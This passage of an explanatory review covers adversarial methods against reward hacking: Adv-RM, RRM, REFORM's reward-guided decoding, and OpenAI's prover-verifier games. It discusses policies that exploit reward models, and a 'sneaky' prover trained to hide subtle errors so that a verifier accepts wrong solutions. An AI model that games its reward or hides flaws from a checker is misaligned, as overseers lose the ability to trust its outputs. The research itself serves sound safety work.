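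Wrong labels are especially harmful here because the target ranks every adversarial pair against its label, so when the label is wrong, the target was right. The loss treats such a pair like any other misranked pair and pushes the new model just as hard to prefer the worse answer. If the second reward model scored an unusual but excellent answer too low, training on that pair would teach the new model to mark down good answers of that kind.

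These errors also differ from the ordinary noise in human labels, which partly cancels out. Suppose that 100 adversarial pairs look alike to the reward model, and that people would prefer the starting model's answer in 79 of them and the found answer in 21. With human labels, the loss would be lowest when the reward model gave the starting model's answer a 79% chance of winning, which is a score lead of log(79/21), or about 1.3 points. Automatic labels favour the starting model's answer in all 100 pairs, so the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, and only the ordinary pairs and the short training run limit the lead. Some of the 21 would probably be ties, and mislabelling those does less damage.

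Automatic labelling also saved only a modest amount of human work at this scale. Labelling two rounds of about a thousand pairs each by hand would require about a fifth as many judgments as HelpSteer2 has answer pairs. Automatic labelling matters more for a developer who wants to repeat the search often without waiting for annotators each time.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, also search for disagreement but leave the labelling to people. They describe Adv-RM as the method closest in purpose to their own. Their method trains two policies, the Leader and the Follower, against an ensemble of preference models. The Leader writes an answer, and the Follower reads it and writes an alternative that makes the ensemble disagree as much as possible about which is better. The Leader learns to write answers that make this difficult. A comparison becomes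 a candidate for human labelling if the ensemble disagrees about it more than about nearly all comparisons from the original policies.

Formenti and colleagues call the link between disagreement and error "only heuristic", since an ensemble's members may disagree even when their average is right. They count a comparison they find as a real error only if the true preference is clear, which excludes near-ties. In small experiments with a simulated judge, their trained policies produced more comparisons that passed the disagreement threshold and reversed the judge's preference.

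### Two rounds of search

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model, and repeated the search against it. They then added the new examples to the enlarged dataset and trained from scratch again. The attack success rate, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, fell over successive rounds. After two rounds the search no longer worked, and they stopped. Policies trained with the resulting reward models also performed best after two rounds, with minimal gain from going further.

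After retraining, Adv-RM's search may fail either because the new reward model no longer has flaws that the search can exploit or because the two reward models have become too similar. Adv-RM detects only errors on which the two models differ. If both train on the added pairs, they learn the same corrections and are more likely to share their remaining errors, which the search would miss.

In the simulation, the policy did best when the reward model had trained on about 1,000 adversarial pairs, and training on more lowered the final gold score. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the answers found by the search are too similar, so the reward model overfits to them. Such similarity is likely because the search uses reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of any trick that works, and the adversarial policy then repeats that trick across prompts. A few hundred answers with gibberish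 in the middle may be enough to teach a reward model to score gibberish lower.

Another possible cause is the way the pairs are built. In every adversarial pair, the chosen answer comes from the starting model and the rejected one from a policy that has moved far away from it. A reward model can therefore get all these pairs right by learning to prefer text that resembles the starting model's. With a modest number of pairs, this preference would act like a mild KL penalty and make RLHF more stable, but with many it could also penalise real improvements. The best gold score rose slightly with 1,000 pairs, so that number did not seriously penalise real improvements, but the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations for the decline beyond it.

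### RRM: borrowed answers instead of found ones

The main competing method in the RLHF experiments, *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), takes its bad answers from elsewhere in the preference data instead of searching for them. An answer to one prompt is usually a bad answer to another, however well written it is.

Liu and colleagues wanted to remove artifacts, their term for features such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase that affect the score regardless of the prompt. Both answers in an ordinary preference pair address the prompt, so a reward model can often pick the chosen one without considering the prompt. If 80% of the chosen answers are longer, a model that always picks the longer answer is 80% accurate. In the data they used, about 60% were longer. When an artifact and real quality always occur together, it's impossible to tell from the data which of them people preferred.

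RRM breaks this link by mixing up the examples. For each prompt, it takes the two original answers and adds four more from two randomly chosen other examples. Six answers can form 15 pairs, of which one is the original, so the method yields 14 new pairs per example:

- Eight of them match an answer to the prompt with a borrowed one. The answer to the prompt is the chosen one, even if it was the rejected one in the original pair.
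- Six match two borrowed answers, and the label is a tie.

A long, neatly formatted recipe that was preferred for its own prompt is now rejected in favor of a short answer about leaves when the prompt is about leaves. Long, neatly formatted answers therefore appear among the rejected ones too, so the reward model has to use the prompt to tell which answer is better.

The researchers started with 700,000 preference pairs and added more, but most of the new pairs were too easy to be useful. They ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. About 1.7 million of 4.9 million pairs passed, bringing the final training set to 2.4 million. This filter also searches for the reward model's errors, but only among existing answers.

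RRM raised the average RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on Google's Gemma-2-9b-it from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on hard chat prompts and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The researchers suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong.

They also used the two reward models to label answers for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's, the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% with the ordinary reward model to 52.5% with RRM. Its average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Under best-of-64 sampling, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 40.5% to 62.8%.

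In another test, Liu and colleagues planted an artifact by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a tenth of the chosen answers before training. They later added the phrase at random to some of the answers in best-of-n sampling. The ordinary reward model picked answers with the phrase more often than RRM did.

### Results in RLHF

Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with four alternatives, all using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy. The first was plain RLHF with a single reward model. The second was RRM, for which they tried adding two, three and five times as much data as the original set contained. The other two were ensembles of reward models, one scoring answers by the mean and the other by the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, which is known as uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO). According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from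 Human Feedback* (2026), Coste and colleagues found that ensembles with cautious scoring rules like UWO reduce reward hacking in simulations similar to those of Gao's group.

In the simulation, Adv-RM matched or beat every alternative on the gold score over three random seeds. Policies trained with it showed little reward hacking, and their answers did not grow much longer. Most of the advantage appeared late in training, after the gold score under plain RLHF had declined. The peak gold score was only slightly higher with Adv-RM.

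Plain RLHF reached its best gold score after about 50 steps. A developer who could see that score would stop there and lose little by not using Adv-RM. In real training, developers can't see the true quality at each step, so Adv-RM is most useful as protection against stopping too late.

For the real-data experiment, the researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the human judgments in HelpSteer2-Preference. They scored the policies' answers to 128 held-out prompts with Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama-Nemotron 70B reward model. Adv-RM gave the most stable training, and its policy improved on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as under plain RLHF. RRM also performed well but was less stable. It changes the data in a different way, so a developer could use both.

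RRM's success is slightly surprising, because borrowed answers never fooled the target when Bukharin and colleagues tried them as attacks. Training on a kind of bad answer can therefore help even if the current reward model already recognises it. One possible reason is that a model trained from scratch has to learn to recognise these answers again, and more examples may make it more reliable. But Adv-RM's greater stability suggests that answers found by search add something that random borrowing doesn't.

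The retrained reward model also did slightly better on ordinary comparisons. *RewardBench* (2025) tests whether a reward model scores a good answer higher than one that is worse for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug or a false statement. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Category | Ordinary training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.21 | 96.09 |
| Hard chat | 61.18 | 64.04 |
| Safety | 85.41 | 85.14 |
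| Reasoning | 89.38 | 90.70 |
| Average | 83.29 | 83.99 |

The 0.7-point gain comes from the hard chat and reasoning categories, while scores in the other two fell slightly. The gain is weak evidence of an improvement, because Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each reward model to keep. They tried four learning rates and evaluated the model every ten steps, so the published figures are the best of many attempts on the same test. The figures do suggest that the adversarial pairs did not seriously reduce ordinary accuracy.

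### What the procedure costs

The paper gives running times on Nvidia A100 processors, from which the total cost follows. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes 4 hours on 8 processors, or 32 processor-hours. Training a policy takes 12 hours on 16 processors, or 192 processor-hours, and so does one adversarial search. Plain RLHF requires one reward model and one policy:

$$32 + 192 = 224$$

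Adv-RM adds a search and a new reward model in each of the two rounds:

$$224 + 2 \times (192 + 32) = 672$$

This is three times as many hours as plain RLHF takes. The searches account for 384 of the 448 additional hours, so a way to find bad answers with much less compute would remove most of the increase.

The total doesn't appear to include training the second reward model. Training one of the same size would add 32 hours, and replacing it for the second round would add another 32, bringing the total to 736. Tuning also takes extra computing, since the researchers tried three values of the weight λ. A large existing model used as the second scorer needs no training, but scoring every answer in the search takes more computing.

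### Strength of the evidence

The retrained reward models and the policies all have 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are harder to overoptimise, so the gain from retraining could be smaller for a large one. It could also be larger, since the search succeeded against public reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. Bukharin and colleagues did not retrain those models, so the effect of size on the gain is untested.

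The real-data test uses only 128 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A difference that persists over many training steps is more convincing than one at a single step, but the steps are not independent tests because the judges score answers to the same prompts each time.

People judged the attacks but not the policies trained with RLHF. The evidence on those policies is the gold score in the simulation and ratings from three models on real data. The experiments at Meta and Yale showed that a policy can learn to mislead even a judge that wasn't used in its training, so steady scores don't rule out hacking that the judges don't detect.

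Two of the three judges also have close ties to the models under test. Llama 405B and Llama-Nemotron 70B are Llama models, like the policy and the reward models. NVIDIA trained Llama-Nemotron only on HelpSteer2 data, the same family of data used to train the tested reward models. If answers with some artifact are rated higher in that data, Llama-Nemotron is likely to score them higher too. It was also the gold model in the simulation and a second scorer in the attacks. Bukharin helped produce HelpSteer2-Preference at NVIDIA, so the data, the judge and the method all come from one company. DeepSeek-R1 is the most independent of the three judges.

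Bukharin and colleagues tested robustness even more narrowly, by running Adv-RM's search again on the retrained reward model. This is a harder test than reusing the old examples, because the adversarial policy can find new kinds of bad answers that score well. But the search uses the same kind of objective as before, so it still misses errors that the reward models share.

A reward model can be resistant to one kind of bad answer and weak against another. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, giving each a good answer and a version altered to exploit a typical weakness. On average they scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84% of cases, but every model did poorly in at least one category. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the good answer higher in only 21% of cases when the altered version left out expressions of uncertainty. Such an answer reads well and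 probably scores well with a second reward model too, so Adv-RM's search would be unlikely to produce it.

### Replication, code and use since 2025

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated the retraining results. The last chapter of Bukharin's doctoral thesis, *Robust and Flexible Reward Modeling for LLM Alignment* (2025), describes the same line of work, so it isn't an independent replication. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closest to an outside test in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They compared their own method with Adv-RM, which did better than plain PPO but was weak against exploits based on biases that both reward models share. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also reports less reward hacking after adversarial training, with an 8-billion-parameter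 policy, but it uses different attacks, so it supports adversarial training in general rather than Adv-RM specifically.

Bukharin and colleagues promised to publish all their code and data, but they don't seem to have done so. Anyone who wants to repeat the work has to rebuild it from the paper, which probably prints the wrong sign for the penalty constant. It is unclear whether NVIDIA or any other developer has used Adv-RM to train a released model.

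## REFORM: using the reward model's own scores to steer the search

REFORM, a method from the University of Maryland, avoids training an adversarial policy, which takes most of the extra computing in Adv-RM. Instead, an existing language model writes an answer one word at a time, and the target reward model's scores steer its choice of words towards an answer that the target misjudges. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) used this search to find both bad answers with high scores and good answers with low scores. After retraining on these answers, their reward models handled clumsy rewritings of good answers better and lost little ordinary accuracy. They did not test whether the retraining delays reward hacking.

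### A known class and a score that contradicts it

A found answer is useful for retraining only if it meets two conditions. Its class, preferred or non-preferred, must be clear, and the target's score must contradict that class. Pathmanathan and Huang make the second condition exact by comparing the found answer with an existing preference pair. Let y₊ be the chosen answer in the pair and y₋ the rejected one, and let y′₊ and y′₋ be a new good answer and a new bad answer to the same prompt. The target makes an error if

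$$r(x, y'_+) < r(x, y_-) \qquad \text{or} \qquad r(x, y_+) < r(x, y'_-)$$

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house. The chosen answer is a refusal that scores 2, and the rejected answer is a set of instructions that scores −1. A refusal written in capitals that scores −2 is an error of the first kind, because it scores below the rejected answer. Misspelt instructions that score 3 are an error of the second kind, because they score above the chosen answer.

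To meet the first condition, Pathmanathan and Huang label each answer they find as good or bad according to which policy wrote it. They train an aligned policy on the preference data to write good answers. To write bad answers, they train another policy on the same data with the chosen and rejected labels swapped in every pair.

Unlike the search by Bukharin and colleagues, REFORM doesn't depend on a second reward model to recognise bad answers. If every reward model overrated bulleted lists, a policy trained on flipped preferences could still write a bad answer with a list, and REFORM's search could keep it.

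### The decoding rule

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. In controlled decoding, a separate scorer influences which token comes next, without changing the language model's weights. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used this technique to steer a model towards high-reward answers. REFORM uses it to look for the reward model's mistakes.

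To write a good answer with a low score, REFORM takes the aligned policy's five most probable next tokens. It adds each one to the unfinished answer, has the target score the result, and favours tokens that lower the score. Choosing by score alone can produce incoherent text, so the rule also takes the policy's own probabilities into account. With V₅ for the five candidates, y_{<i} for the answer so far and π for the aligned policy, the rule should read

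$$y_i = \arg\min_{v \in V_5}\Big[\, r(x, y_{<i}v) - \alpha \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \Big]$$

The constant α sets how much the policy's probabilities count. For a bad answer with a high score, the rule uses the policy trained on flipped preferences, π₋, and looks for the maximum:

$$y_i = \arg\max_{v \in V_5}\Big[\, r(x, y_{<i}v) + \alpha \log \pi_-(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \Big]$$

The paper prints a plus sign in the first rule as well. That must be a mistake, because the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so minimising with a plus sign would favour unlikely tokens. The table shows the effect with invented numbers and α = 1, for a refusal that so far reads "That would be".

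| Next word | Probability | Target's score | With plus sign | With minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| illegal | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.69 | 1.71 |
| ILLEGAL | 0.10 | −1.5 | −3.80 | 0.80 |
| illegally | 0.01 | 0.5 | −4.11 | 5.11 |

The search picks the candidate with the smallest value. With the minus sign it picks "ILLEGAL", which keeps the refusal intact and lowers the score sharply, while the plus sign leads it to "illegally", which is ungrammatical and lowers the score less. Pathmanathan and Huang print the minus sign in a version for a 2026 workshop, and the code in the paper's appendix also favours likely tokens.

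The code also differs from the formula in how it chooses tokens. It converts the scores into probabilities, adds the policy's probabilities with equal weight, and draws the next token at random from the result. It also rescales the numbers repeatedly, which flattens the differences between tokens. Judging by the comments, each rescaling appears to be a softmax, which turns numbers into probabilities, and the listed temperature is 0.6. With those settings, a token that the policy is almost certain about is chosen only about 35% of the time when the target gives all five candidates the same score. This may be why many of the published examples contain broken words.

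Scoring an unfinished answer is also an approximation, because the reward model learned from complete answers. Ideally, the search would average the model's scores over all the ways the answer could continue, but that would take too much computation. Pathmanathan and Huang cite earlier experiments in which scoring the unfinished text worked well enough. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* includes a theoretical analysis in which earlier reward-guided methods favour sub-optimal sequences. REFORM's search can therefore miss errors that appear only in the finished answer.

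Searching for an answer of 512 tokens, the maximum in the code, requires 2,560 evaluations by the reward model. The developer also has to train the policy for bad answers, unless they steer an existing model instead. Pathmanathan and Huang don't report running times, so we don't know how much time REFORM saves over Adv-RM.

### When the writer's class is the wrong label

Human comparisons show only that one answer is better than another, but REFORM treats "preferred" as a property of a single answer. This works best when preferred and rejected answers are very different, as when one refuses a dangerous request and the other fulfills it. For a question about autumn leaves, a policy trained on flipped preferences might write an explanation only slightly worse than usual, or no worse. The distinction can be unclear even in safety data. In one published example, a user asks how to steal personal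 data, and both the chosen and the rejected answer explain how.

The steering adds to the problem because a reward model is right more often than wrong, so tokens that lower its score will often make the answer worse. The search for misjudged good answers therefore also finds answers that are no longer good. The policy's probabilities limit this effect, but only among the five candidates and only as strongly as the rule weights them.

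Some of the published examples seem to have this fault. One user asks what to put in a shampoo bottle as a prank. The rejected answer, which scores 0.73, suggests dirt or cat litter, and crushed vitamin capsules that might cause an allergic reaction. REFORM's supposedly better answer is a rambling refusal that warns of a "bad rabbbiath" and apologises in broken English. The target scores it −3.56, and a reader could easily agree with that order. Another user asks for the website of the dark web. The rejected answer mentions the Tor browser and advises caution, while REFORM's answer is a long, confused refusal. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model to prefer a garbled refusal to a usable answer.

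Pathmanathan and Huang also allow the two policies to be obtained with less compute, by using the reward model to steer an ordinary model's writing. This makes the labels partly circular. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of bad answer, steering towards high scores will produce such answers, and they will be labelled as preferred.

Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, checked the class of the found answers by grading how harmful each one was. The closer an answer's grade was to the original's, the better it did on this check. The check can't detect a harmless answer that is useless or garbled. A separate readability measure used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to estimate how predictable the text was.

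The same test also compared REFORM with two simpler searches. One asked a large language model to alter an answer at random, and the other asked it to change a named attribute, such as clarity or harmlessness. REFORM was better at finding good answers with low scores, which the simpler searches mostly missed. It did about as well as the simpler searches at finding bad answers with high scores, the kind that matters most for reward hacking. When REFORM considered ten or more candidate tokens instead of five, it found more of these bad answers, but they were less readable.

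With a reward model built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the search found a weakness that nobody had specified. It produced Chinese refusals to English questions, and the reward model scored them below harmful answers in English. One of the refusals breaks down into repetitions of the Chinese word for "ring", so its low score was at least partly deserved.

### From found answers to a new reward model

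REFORM searches only on prompts from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss, which are the pairs the reward model ranks correctly by the widest margins. Pathmanathan and Huang chose these pairs because their earlier work on data poisoning found that low-loss examples strongly influence what a reward model learns, even though they produce only small updates to its weights. The wide margins also make the test demanding, because a found answer's score must differ greatly from the original answer's to reverse the ranking.

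For each selected pair, the search writes a good answer and a bad one. A filter keeps only those that the target misjudges by the two inequalities above. The remaining answers enter training in two forms:

- A good answer that scored too low becomes the chosen answer, and the original rejected answer stays rejected.
- A bad answer that scored too high becomes the rejected answer, and the original chosen answer stays chosen.

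Only the second form is an adversarial pair in the sense used for Adv-RM, because the first trains the reward model to raise a score.

Pathmanathan and Huang used two sets of human comparisons about safety, Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless (HH) data and BeaverTails from Peking University. The table gives the number of training pairs, including those for RRM, which adds borrowed answers.

| Data set | Original | REFORM | RRM |
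|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 42,537 | 46,790 | 340,296 |
| BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 | 591,256 |

RRM multiplies the data by eight, while REFORM adds 10%. The REFORM paper describes the addition as 5%, but that is the share of pairs selected for the search. Five per cent of the HH pairs is about 2,127, and two new answers for each would give 4,254 new pairs, almost exactly the 4,253 that REFORM added. The filter therefore seems to have removed nothing, although Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that the search often failed to find misjudged bad answers. The table may count the new pairs before filtering.

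REFORM trains a new reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs together. Continuing to train the old model on the new pairs alone lowered its accuracy on BeaverTails from 68.75% to 51.51%, barely above chance. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representations raised that only to 52.32%. Accuracy likely fell because every new pair contradicts the old model's ranking, so a model trained only on such pairs can fit them by reversing its scores, including the ones that were right.

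### Robustness to rewritten answers

To test the retrained models, Pathmanathan and Huang had Llama 3 70B rewrite the chosen answers in held-out pairs in four ways: making them long-winded, putting harmful words in capitals, repeating harmful words, or misspelling them. They then measured how much less often the reward model scored the rewritten answer above the original rejected one.

The ordinary reward models lost much of their accuracy. REFORM's lost less on average, whether the base model was Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 14B. They were also more robust than models trained with RRM. Pathmanathan and Huang report one exception, a slight drop for capitalisation, which is surprising because odd capitals are among the weaknesses the search had found. In the abstract of the ACL conference version, they put the average improvement at 35 to 45% but do not define the measure there.

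All four tests alter good answers and check that they still score well. None checks that bad answers score low, so the tests measure a different property from resistance to reward hacking. The published scores suggest that the two properties can conflict. The column for the retrained model is headed "Rejected Reward", apparently a misprint.

| Chosen answer | Original reward model | Retrained with REFORM |
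|---|---|---|
| Opinion on the burka | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| The same, long-winded | −15.4 | 4.5 |
| Description of a cyberattack | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| The same, with repeated words | −8.4 | 8.8 |

The original model's scores drop sharply, which is the weakness the test is meant to detect. The retrained model passes, but it scores both rewritten texts above the clean originals, the repetitive one by more than 5 points. A policy trained against this model could learn to repeat itself. The rewriting also changed the question, and the long-winded text as printed stops mid-sentence, so a low score for it is not clearly a mistake.

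Ordinary accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on HH and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. Each test used 512 pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs, and both could be due to chance. The low starting accuracy matters more for REFORM. The original models rank roughly a third of held-out pairs opposite to the human label, so scores that contradict an answer's supposed class are common even without a search.

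### Policies trained with the new scores

Pathmanathan and Huang used the reward models in best-of-16 sampling, PPO and DPO. For DPO, the starting model wrote two answers to each prompt and the reward model labelled the better one. Gemini then graded the resulting answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). Under all three methods, REFORM's policies were slightly less harmful than those trained with the original reward model, and their text was about as readable. Diversity changed little. With PPO and the Mistral reward model, the policy's wording became slightly more varied and its meaning slightly less varied, while with DPO both became slightly less varied.

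These grades don't measure helpfulness, so a policy that refused every request would get the best possible grade. In one example from the paper, the PPO policy responds to a question about controlling pigeon numbers by questioning whether it may answer, and gives no information. The reward model's scores are some evidence against a general shift towards refusal. After retraining, the score for a factual answer to "What is crack cocaine?" rose from −19.6 to 6.1, and the score for sensible advice to an environmental regulator about bribes rose from −11.2 to 9.0. The score for instructions on robbing a gas station stayed negative, at −4.75. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the original model had penalised harmless answers for features unrelated to harm.

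They also address the risk that a reward model tolerant of clumsy text will encourage it. They argue that this won't happen unless the starting model already produces such text, because the KL penalty and best-of-n sampling both tie the results to that model. The argument is sound for best-of-16 but weaker for long reinforcement learning, where the KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking in the experiments at Meta and Yale. The PPO runs used early stopping, so they provide little evidence about late training, where Adv-RM showed its main advantage.

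Pathmanathan and Huang suggest combining REFORM with other methods and don't present it as a complete solution to reward hacking. The search finds examples of errors, but identifying their causes would require a separate analysis. The search also can't cover every way of phrasing an answer, so they don't claim robustness to all paraphrases. They expect that guaranteeing it would require working with the model's internal representations of text. They didn't have people label the answers the search found because of the cost, but they recommend a round of human comparisons where a developer can afford it. People could then remove the garbled refusals before the reward model learns to prefer them.

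## Prover-verifier games: an adversary with an answer key

Adv-RM and REFORM can only estimate which of the answers they find are bad. School mathematics removes most of this uncertainty, because each problem has a known answer and a program can check whether a solution reaches it. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used such problems to train one model to write wrong solutions that a second model would accept, then retrained the second model to reject them. They mainly wanted to make solutions more legible, meaning easier for a person or a weaker model to check, but their experiments also show how adversarial training works when the labels are reliable.

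### How the game works

The game, adapted from a 2021 proposal by Anil and colleagues, has two players, both language models from the GPT-4 family. The verifier reads a problem and a solution and returns a score, so it is a reward model for mathematics. The prover writes the solutions, and its prompt assigns it either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it gets a high reward when the verifier scores its solution high, but the solution must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. The sneaky prover is therefore an adversarial policy against the verifier. Its prompt instructs it to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point it out.

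The problems came from GSM8K, enlarged with 100,000 synthetic examples from ChatGPT. Kirchner and colleagues split them in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem. Each round has two phases:

- The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Its examples come from the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with as many correct solutions as wrong ones.
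- The prover trains against the new verifier, using PPO with a small KL penalty. Its solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

Both models return to their initial weights at the start of each round, so only the verifier's training data change from round to round. The paper omits the minus sign before the logarithm in the verifier's loss. This must be a misprint, because minimising the loss as printed would teach the verifier to prefer wrong solutions.

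In the paper's theorem, the verifier commits to a way of scoring, and the prover responds as well as it can. The game can then settle only at the ideal outcome, where the helpful prover is always right and always accepted, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. If the verifier accepted even one wrong solution, the sneaky prover would switch to it, and the verifier's loss would be higher than necessary. The proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution and that both players find their best moves, which training real neural networks does not guarantee.

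### The reward rule

For each problem and role, the prover writes several solutions. Subtracting their average score from each solution's score V gives V′, which is positive if the verifier prefers that solution to the average one. The reward that worked best was

$$R = \begin{cases} c \cdot h \cdot V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where c is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and h is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role.

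In one problem from the paper, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. Suppose the prover writes the same four solutions in both roles, and they get the invented scores below, which average 0.4.

| Solution | Answer | V | V′ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 45 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
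| Clear, with one slip | 36 | 1.5 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| Correct but muddled | 45 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| Nonsense | 12 | −2.0 | −2.4 | −1 | −1 |

Training makes the prover more likely to write the clear, correct solution in the helpful role and the one with the slip in the sneaky role. The helpful prover gets no more reward for the muddled solution than for nonsense, even though the muddled solution's answer is right. Kirchner and colleagues chose this so that the prover would prioritize being convincing over being right in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role.

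They also tried a rule that gives a reward of V when the solution's correctness fits the role and −2 otherwise, so the helpful prover would get 0.1 for the muddled solution. This rule seems fairer but worked less well, because the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles and that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the mistake. To test this, they trained a very small classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. Under the fairer rule, the classifier could do this easily throughout training. Under the first rule, it was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance in the last. A reward model trained on Adv-RM's pairs could easily learn the same shortcut of recognising style instead of mistakes.

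### Five rounds of attack and retraining

In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. During the first few rounds, the sneaky prover learned to write wrong solutions that scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. It needed more training steps with each round, and eventually it struggled to do so at all.

The early wrong solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while the later ones tended to have a single flaw in otherwise sound text. In a problem from the third round, two flatmates need enough paint to cover 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution's only mistake is to divide 1,150 by 400 and get 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raises the answer from three gallons to four. GPT-4, which graded the solutions piece by piece, still found a bad piece in most of them, but the average grade of the pieces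 rose.

The sneaky and helpful provers are one model with two prompts, so the sneaky attacks might have slowed only because the same weights were also trained for the helpful role. Kirchner and colleagues therefore attacked the verifiers again with separate provers trained only to be sneaky. They trained these provers with both reward rules above and a third that rewarded only the verifier's score. These attacks also took longer against verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three attacks for 8,000 steps. Two of the three kept succeeding until round 4 against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

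In another test, the verifier picked the highest-scoring solution from a set in which exactly half were correct. Verifiers from later rounds picked a correct one more often. But each verifier chose among solutions from its own round's helpful prover, so clearer solutions may explain part of the gain.

These results cover a few attacks on one kind of problem. The experiments provide neither a guarantee against every strategy a prover might use nor a bound on average error over a set of tasks, two things that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes.

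The relative size of the prover and verifier also mattered. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, measured in compute, training became unstable and the prover filled its solutions with phrases about defining "useful concepts". A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. Adv-RM's retraining, however, worked with a policy and reward models of the same size.

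A variant without roles is closest to ordinary RLHF. The prover was trained only to raise the verifier's score, until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. The researchers then used the answer key to label solutions from the whole run and trained the next verifier on them. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in each round. Ordinary reward hacking can therefore supply useful examples if they are labeled reliably.

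### Can people check the solutions?

As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover with no verifier. A program rewarded it for a correct final answer and ignored the rest of the text. Accuracy rose sharply, but the solutions grew longer as the prover solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. At about 8,000 steps accuracy dropped, because the solutions were reaching the maximum length. The reward was exact, so this isn't reward hacking in the sense of a mistaken score. Training reinforced whatever text led to the right answer, whether or not a reader could follow it.

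Seventy-five people then judged solutions from this prover, from the starting model and from the helpful prover after each round. They had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw an even mix of correct and wrong solutions, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging solutions from a model trained heavily for correctness as they did on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems the prover couldn't reliably solve, where checking is most useful. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate from round to round, and by the end they judged its solutions as accurately as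 the starting model's. The game thus made the model more accurate but left its solutions only as easy to check as they were at the start.

The strict time limit probably exaggerates the difference, because it penalizes any long solution, even a clear one. The instructions also asked people to assess the whole solution, while the researchers labeled solutions as correct or wrong by their final answers, so someone who spotted a real flaw in a solution that reached the right answer would presumably have been marked wrong.

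The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to detect is weaker. It comes from a pilot with 10 people, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy fell in later rounds, but either subtler flaws or tiredness could explain the drop. The paper acknowledges this problem in its appendix but reports the drop as a finding in its abstract.

### What legibility cost

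According to OpenAI, training with the game raises accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone. OpenAI's original paper calls this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

Several features of the training could have contributed to it. The reward rule gives no credit for correct solutions that the verifier scores low, and hard problems probably produce many of these. The helpful prover's accuracy also fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover. The same text also had to serve as both the prover's working and its explanation. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another turn its working into a readable proof.

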